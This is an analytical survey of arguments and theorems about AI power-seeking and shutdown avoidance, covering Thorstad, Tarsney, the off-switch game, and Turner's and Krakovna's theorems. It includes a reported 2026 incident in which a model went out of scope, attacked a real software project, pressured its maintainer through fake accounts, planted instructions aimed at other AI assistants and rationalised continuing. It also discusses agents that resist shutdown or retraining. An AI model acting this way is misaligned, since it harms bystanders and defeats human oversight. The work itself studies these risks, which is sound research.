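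Some argue that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that these agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" covers trivial faults as well as terrible ones. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if the agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

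The usual evidence for such severe misalignment is that rewards are misspecified, goals misgeneralise and bad goals are hard to detect. Thorstad accepts that all of this happens but doubts that it is severe enough. In one case of goal misgeneralisation, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. In another, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where there were many of them cut them down too fast in new surroundings. Both were simple systems with narrow training. Thorstad expects broader training to leave less room for such mistakes, and says that language models have a good grasp of human values. He knows of no example of misgeneralisation nearly as severe as the argument requires.

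Thorstad is right that misalignment alone doesn't imply catastrophic power-seeking. But a reward function that omits something gives it a weight of zero, which is the most severe underweighting possible short of valuing the harm itself. A robot with no penalty for theft will steal for any gain, however small. It therefore matters whether capable agents will have goals that leave out something vital, or goals that include everything important with slightly wrong weights. Thorstad shows that the case for catastrophe needs to settle this question, but he doesn't establish that the answer is reassuring.

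### Power as a wider range of prospects

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a precise version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He represents a situation as a decision tree that branches at each choice and chance event and ends in a set of possible outcomes. Each of the agent's possible plans produces a lottery over those outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

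To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, Tarsney imagines drawing its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and the agent must care at least a little which outcome occurs. It then maximises expected utility. He defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between a more powerful situation and a less powerful one:

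- Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation.
- Convergence is strict if the agent is more likely to choose it than not.
- Convergence is absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

The strength of the convergence depends on what "more powerful" means. Suppose one café offers coffee or tea, and another offers coffee, tea or cocoa. If no agent likes two drinks equally, a third of random agents like cocoa best and choose the second café. The others can get their favourite drink at either café, so they choose between them by coin toss. In total, two thirds choose the second café, so convergence is strict but not absolute. Tarsney proves that strict convergence holds whenever one situation offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more.

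Absolute convergence requires a means that helps an agent whichever outcome it prefers. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and a resource would let the agent raise the probability of any one of them to a half, with the other two at a quarter each. Every agent that cares which outcome occurs wants this resource. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an agent, the resource raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625. The agent would accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome to get it, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

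Counting options while ignoring which ones they are gives a weaker result. Suppose a fixed lottery gives coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and cocoa with probability 1/6. The alternative is a choice between two lotteries that also give cocoa with probability 1/6. The first gives tea with probability 1/2 and coffee with probability 1/3, and the second gives tea with probability 2/3 and coffee with probability 1/6. Swapping the labels on coffee and tea turns the fixed lottery into the first of these, so the alternative seems to offer more power. Yet everyone who prefers coffee to tea takes the fixed lottery, while everyone who prefers tea takes the alternative. A random agent is equally likely to do either, so convergence is only weak.

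Tarsney uses these results to support several of the instrumental goals on the traditional list. Survival usually widens an agent's range of lotteries, because a destroyed agent has only one left and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information can't narrow the range, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money or computing power can increase an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney notes that these are idealisations, because nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

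### When power predicts behaviour

Many pairs of situations can't be ranked by power in a way that holds for most goals. To prove this, Tarsney compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An easily pleased agent values nine at 1 and one at 0, and a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and nine at 0.

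| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can triple one outcome's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent, for which only one outcome is bad, wants protection from that outcome, while a hard-to-please agent, for which only one outcome is good, wants a better chance of reaching it. We can't predict which kind of power a random agent will prefer unless we know something about how it got its goals.

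This problem does not arise with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better than to have it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Even then, the agent has to weigh seeking power against its other prospects. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt to seize power would bring about the worst. If its ordinary prospects are worth 0.3, it gains from trying whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if they are worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. In a world where many powerful agents keep each other in check, attempts to gain power would be risky and rarely achieve anything close to full control, so the thesis would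 predict much less.

An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. His theorems require fewer assumptions about goals than the ones other researchers have proved for Markov decision processes, but we can't use either kind to predict what goals training will produce.

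### Is the thesis trivial, unclear or mistaken?

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), warns that the thesis can become true by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve your ends without sacrificing anything, then power is obviously useful, and we learn nothing about AI by saying so. Tarsney replies that his definitions don't mention the agent's own ends, and that his results have implications for behaviour. For instance, the agent that accepted a 20% risk of its worst outcome was making a real sacrifice for power. This answers the objection that the thesis is trivial, but Tarsney's results don't settle another argument that Thorstad attributes to Gallow, that an agent that likes to keep its options open may have reason not to disempower people, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

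Nathaniel Sharadin objects that the thesis depends on what it means to promote a goal. On one common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this account doesn't specify what to compare the act with. Buying a second van makes tomorrow's deliveries more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than setting off now in the first van. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its main rival supports the alarming conclusions. A reward maximiser doesn't need a baseline for comparison, because it picks the plan with the highest expected return. The objection is still a useful warning, because acquiring a resource may be better for an agent than doing nothing but worse than getting on with its task.

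In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rational agents must preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, so an agent that has abandoned a goal doesn't violate this requirement by no longer pursuing it. But an agent may foresee the change. On the evening before its retraining, the parcel robot still has its old reward function, and by that function, allowing the retraining has a much lower expected return than preventing it. A maximiser would therefore prevent it. This reply applies only to agents that look ahead and judge the future by their present goals. If the robot's goal changed without warning, the robot would have no reason to change it back.

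### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to accept shutdown if it is unsure what it should maximise. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility but which doesn't know exactly what the person values. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

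Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, and switches the robot off if the act would be harmful.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because the decision carries information. It avoids an average loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 compared with acting at once, and gains an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 compared with switching off. Its advantage over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of these, 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad.

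Uncertainty about the reward gives the robot a reason to defer only if the person's decision carries information about that reward. If something random, such as a lightning strike, decided whether the robot was switched off, deferring would give an average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. An ordinary agent in a Markov decision process can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave in exactly the same way, as long as it can't learn more about the reward. In this game, the robot can learn more from the person's decision.

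People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes, letting the person decide is worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 4.6. Its value falls to zero at an error rate of 3/7, or about 43%, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The person allows an act of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the person would allow the good act 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 3.4.

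A confident robot is more likely to bypass the person. Suppose it believes that an act is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and letting the person decide is worth 9.9 if the person never errs. Deferring is better by only 0.2, and this advantage disappears if the person errs more than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This can be good, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child turn it off, but it is dangerous if the robot is wrong. A robot that keeps learning about the person's preferences also becomes more certain, so its reason to defer weakens over time.

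*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any degree of human irrationality. Even if the person is perfectly rational, always waiting for permission may not be the best choice when the robot and the person know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The robot knows which version its code works on, but neither knows what the other knows. If the robot always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing what the code will do. The person's best policy is then to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1.75. The pair can do better if the robot sometimes runs the code without waiting.

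In the game, the robot's goal is to serve the person, and it treats the person's decision as evidence about how to do so. A designer would have to build or train an agent with that goal. The parcel robot that hid its switch maximised a fixed reward function, so its owner's wish to turn it off was not evidence about what to maximise.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software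 project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model began to answer more often than not, with about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the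 researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning. They think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but say that this is difficult to analyse.

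The model used the fake accounts and the malicious code to get the data it had been asked to find. The incident shows that a current model will sometimes seek access and influence in ways that harm other people when this seems to help with its task. It doesn't show that the model wanted power for its own sake, or even that it sought power as a general-purpose means. To show that, the researchers would have had to find it collecting accounts that its task didn't require, or keeping its access after it had the data. Evidence from one kind of task also can't show that agents with many different goals converge on the same means.

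A larger set of tests supports Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to agents and what they will pursue. Researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
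| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

All the models had the same assigned goals, but they differed greatly in how often they used the same harmful means. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so they might attack more often where it was easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But these newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better goals.

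## Theorems about power-seeking in reward maximisers

The tests of Mythos 5 and its successors involved a few models with the same assigned tasks, so a claim about agents with many different goals needs other support. Several researchers have tried to prove such a claim mathematically. In the best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner, the lead author, later wrote the essay arguing that a trained agent need not pursue reward. The 2019 result depends on special definitions of "power" and "most".

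### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a given state, they draw reward functions at random, work out the best the agent could do from that state under each one, and take the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V⋆(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in the state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the return into an average reward per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

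Suppose the parcel robot can switch itself off, or go into the hall and from there into the kitchen, the study or the pantry. It then stays off or in that room forever. If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. From the hall, the robot can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the hall has a POWER of 3/4 and going there counts as seeking power.

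The optimal action does not necessarily seek POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because for them the higher-POWER state is a detour.

### Counting permutations

POWER depends on the distribution from which we draw reward functions. If every draw gave all the reward to the off state, the off state would be the most powerful one. To avoid relying on a single distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative.

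If the hall has a reward of 0, and the off state and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible arrangements. When discounting is negligible, the robot goes wherever the reward is 4. That is the off state in 6 arrangements and one of the rooms in the other 18, so carrying on is optimal in those 18.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If switching off is optimal in an arrangement, swapping the rewards of the off state and the kitchen makes carrying on optimal. Two different arrangements can't become the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. Carrying on is therefore optimal in at least as many arrangements as switching off. Swapping with the study or the pantry also works, and each swap puts the 4 in a different room. Each of the 6 arrangements in which switching off is optimal therefore corresponds to three in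 which carrying on is optimal.

The robot also avoids the kitchen in 18 of the 24 arrangements, so the count does not single out shutdown. Turner and colleagues show more generally that agents maximising average reward tend not to settle in any particular end state. This tendency matters more for shutdown because shutdown is irreversible and leads to a single state, while staying on leads to many. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost has one outcome left, while a player who survives can still reach thousands.

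### How the count changes

The rooms are one step further away than the off state, so stronger discounting makes them less attractive. Carrying on is optimal only if γ times the best room's reward exceeds the reward for being off.

| Discount factor γ | Arrangements in which carrying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| between 0.75 and 1 | 18 of 24 |
| between 0.5 and 0.75 | 12 of 24 |
| between 0.25 and 0.5 | 6 of 24 |
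| below 0.25 | 0 of 24 |

At γ = 0.6, for instance, a reward of 4 in a room counts as 2.4, which is worse than being off if being off gives a reward of 3, but better if it gives 2.

Longer delays have the same effect. At γ = 0.9, the count stays at 18 if the rooms are two steps further away than the off state, but falls to 12 at three steps, 6 at seven and 0 at fourteen. If switching off instead takes three steps longer than reaching a room, carrying on is optimal in all 24 arrangements, because a reward of 4 for being off is discounted to 2.9 and the best room's reward is at least 3.

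Having more possible outcomes helps the robot only if it can choose among them. If chance picks the room, carrying on is worth the average of the three rooms' rewards and is optimal in only 12 arrangements, even when discounting is negligible.

Another theorem by Turner and colleagues holds at every discount factor but requires a stricter symmetry. The options after one action must include an exact copy of the options after the other, with the same timing. The house does not meet this condition because the robot has to pass through the hall, but it would meet it if the robot could also stay in the hall forever. In that case, with rewards from 1 to 5 assigned to the off state, the hall and the rooms, carrying on is optimal in 96 of 120 arrangements when γ is near 1, and still in 60 when γ is near 0.

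### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. Suppose that whenever a parameter leads the procedure to switch the robot off, n different permutations of that parameter would lead it to keep the robot on. If the permuted parameters are all allowed and all distinct, then in each orbit (the set of all permutations of a given parameter), at least n times as many parameters lead to keeping the robot on as to switching it off.

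Many procedures meet this condition, including some very bad ones. A robot that always seeks the end state with the lowest reward also carries on in 18 of the 24 arrangements. One that picks an end state at random carries on three times in four, whatever the rewards are. A robot that always switches itself off does not meet the condition, because no change of parameter affects its behaviour. Because the condition is so general, the theorem is harder to interpret as a result about seeking power, since a robot that chooses at random isn't seeking anything.

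The result also depends on what the parameter applies to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that every move except climbing down is fatal. If the parameter assigns rewards to the moves themselves, most of its permutations favour one of the four fatal moves. If it assigns rewards to later outcomes, most permutations favour survival, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect self-preservation from an agent whose objective is deontological, meaning that it scores actions directly. Turner and Tadepalli consider such agents less worrying but also less useful.

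Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. Go-Explore is much better at exploring, so changing the values of a key and a sword can change where its agent goes. In 2022, they thought that reinforcement learning agents were safe because they could not learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. Their argument is less reassuring now that Mythos 5 has carried out an elaborate attack on a software project.

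### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that an agent could have learned in training. Its "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the agent in the coin game, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

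After training, the agent enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. It never visited the states ahead during training, so permuting their rewards doesn't affect whether a goal is compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar call a state recurrent if the agent can keep returning to it. They prove that if the agent can reach n recurrent states and discounting is weak enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make it avoid shutdown.

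In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect a recurrent state's reward repeatedly. Discounting is weak enough when the discounted visits to the recurrent state add up to more than 1. For the parcel robot, with γ = 0.9 and one step in the hall, they add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The theorem guarantees that at least three-quarters of goals favour carrying on. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all 24 arrangements favour it, because even when the reward for shutdown is 4, the best room is worth 9 × 3 = 27.

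Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. If the rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4 instead, all 24 arrangements favour switching off, just as switching off was best for the parcel robot when its electricity cost more than its deliveries earned. This reversal does not occur in Turner and colleagues' model, where the off state keeps producing rewards forever. The prediction therefore depends on whether shutdown ends all reward or is a state with a continuing reward. It is not obvious which would describe a trained agent's goal.

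The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Shutdown must also be new to the agent, so the theorem does not apply if developers have trained the agent to shut down on request. In that case, changing the reward for shutdown could make the goal inconsistent with the training.

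The least realistic assumption is that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set. A robot that has learned to value delivered parcels in one house will probably value them in the next one too, but the theorem treats every rearrangement of the rewards for unfamiliar states as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

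### From a count to a prediction

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. This matters because their count covers reward functions in general, while a robot's behaviour depends on the one it has. They say, for example, that most reward functions favour not breaking a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But the parcel robot breaks the vase whenever it takes the shortcut, because its designer rewarded delivery and forgot the vase.

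Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, concludes that the theorems show at most that designers must use some judgement. Turner and colleagues can reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but supporting that reply requires evidence about how designers choose rewards and what training does with them. In the previous section, the robot that hid its switch had an ordinary reward for deliveries, and we could work out, without considering any permutations, that it would resist shutdown.

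In his later paper, Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. He compares an AI system with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give the values of a robber, but this doesn't mean the person was lucky not to become one. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations of the values would favour a crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one.

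Defenders can answer that we understand how people acquire decent values better than we understand what a neural network learns. This is a good reason to be uncertain about the network's goals, but uncertainty doesn't make every permutation equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's approach is more promising because it at least excludes goals that conflict with training. To predict behaviour, it would also need an account of how networks generalise to new situations.

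Thorstad (2024) also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity while modelling them with simple reinforcement learning. This objection seems weaker, because a Markov decision process describes the choices an agent faces and what they lead to, so an optimal policy could come from very sophisticated reasoning. But he is right that the theorems don't show that capable agents will lack moral motives.

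### Rewards for actions and histories

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about rewards for states, but real rewards can also depend on actions or on the whole history. This can completely remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose a robot has two buttons and presses one of them at each of three steps. Pressing the left button first switches it off, and pressing the right button first lets it carry on. In the formal model, a robot that is off still has the same actions, but they do nothing. There are then eight possible sequences of button presses, four of which begin with switching off. If each sequence has a different reward, the best sequence begins with switching off in exactly half of the ways of assigning those rewards to the sequences.

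We could exclude unnatural reward functions, such as those that reward a machine for pressing dead buttons, but that would require an assumption about the agent's goal, which counting reward functions was meant to avoid. Tarsney criticises the theorems for relying on rewards that add up over time and on particular kinds of environment. His more general framework requires neither.

### Keeping options open and disempowering people

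Agents that keep their options open will not necessarily take power from people. The parcel robot, for example, gains POWER by walking into the hall, which harms nobody. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that when discounting is weak, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a set of software tools called POWERplay can measure incentives to seek POWER in small grid environments, including ones with several agents, but it is still unknown whether trained frontier models represent shutdown as a loss.

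Thorstad argues that the theorems support the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why we couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. Defenders can point out that an agent that resists shutdown already takes some control away from the people who want to turn it off. That would be a serious failure, but much less than permanent control over everyone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that we need further strong premises to conclude from the usefulness of self-preservation that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult.

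An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) is more directly about taking resources. As Thorstad describes it, the model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise the sum of its utilities for each region. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it will take that region's resources whenever they would increase its utility elsewhere, which would be disastrous for the inhabitants. But the result assumes that the agent doesn't care about the region where people live, so the case for danger again depends on what the agent values.

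### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad also tries to show that counting states leads to absurd conclusions. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state could be some internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

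Replacing the parcel robot's off state with nine dream states would make twelve end states in all. When discounting is negligible, carrying on would then be optimal in only a quarter of the arrangements, down from three quarters. If these fractions predicted what robots do, designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding dream states.

A defender of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then the danger of power-seeking would be easy to fix. The more plausible reply is that a sensible agent would value the dream states about equally because they hardly differ. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states.

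Defenders can recover part of the argument by counting only differences that matter to the agent. Suppose a robot cares only about how many parcels it delivers tomorrow. If it switches off or enters Dreamland, it delivers 0. If it carries on, it can deliver any number from 0 to 10. However we assign eleven different rewards to these numbers, carrying on is at least as good, and in ten cases out of eleven it is strictly better. Adding more dream states doesn't change this result. But the result depends on knowing that the robot cares only about parcels. If it cared about what it dreamed, Dreamland might be the better choice.

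### Turner's reservations

Turner has become one of the strongest critics of his own theorems. In a note added to their paper, Turner and colleagues write that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which they say is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, but not in others. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk), Turner writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. He describes both of his papers on these theorems as "irrelevant counting arguments".

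His essay quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against drawing conclusions about neural networks by counting. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. A function that fits all the examples could still give any of 19,999 possible sums for each new problem, and only one would be right, so nearly all such functions are useless on new problems. If training picked one of the functions that fit the examples at random, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but networks do learn it.

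Belrose and Pope criticised the argument that more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. Their objection also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's random choice among training-compatible goals. Turner says that a better argument would require estimating how many of a network's parameter settings produce each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions. Networks that learn addition show that counting functions can be badly misleading, but they don't show that networks will learn the goals their designers intended.

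Turner's optimism in that essay also has limits, because he was discussing language models with pretraining and light training on human feedback, and he set aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When a reader asked about very long reinforcement learning on the results of varied tasks, he agreed that it could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency may well produce agency. He has also said that the theorems are still informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, though not about optimal policies for a reward function. For an agent that plans this way, the relevant permutations would be of the goals it has learned, and researchers would have to find out how training makes some of those goals more likely than others.
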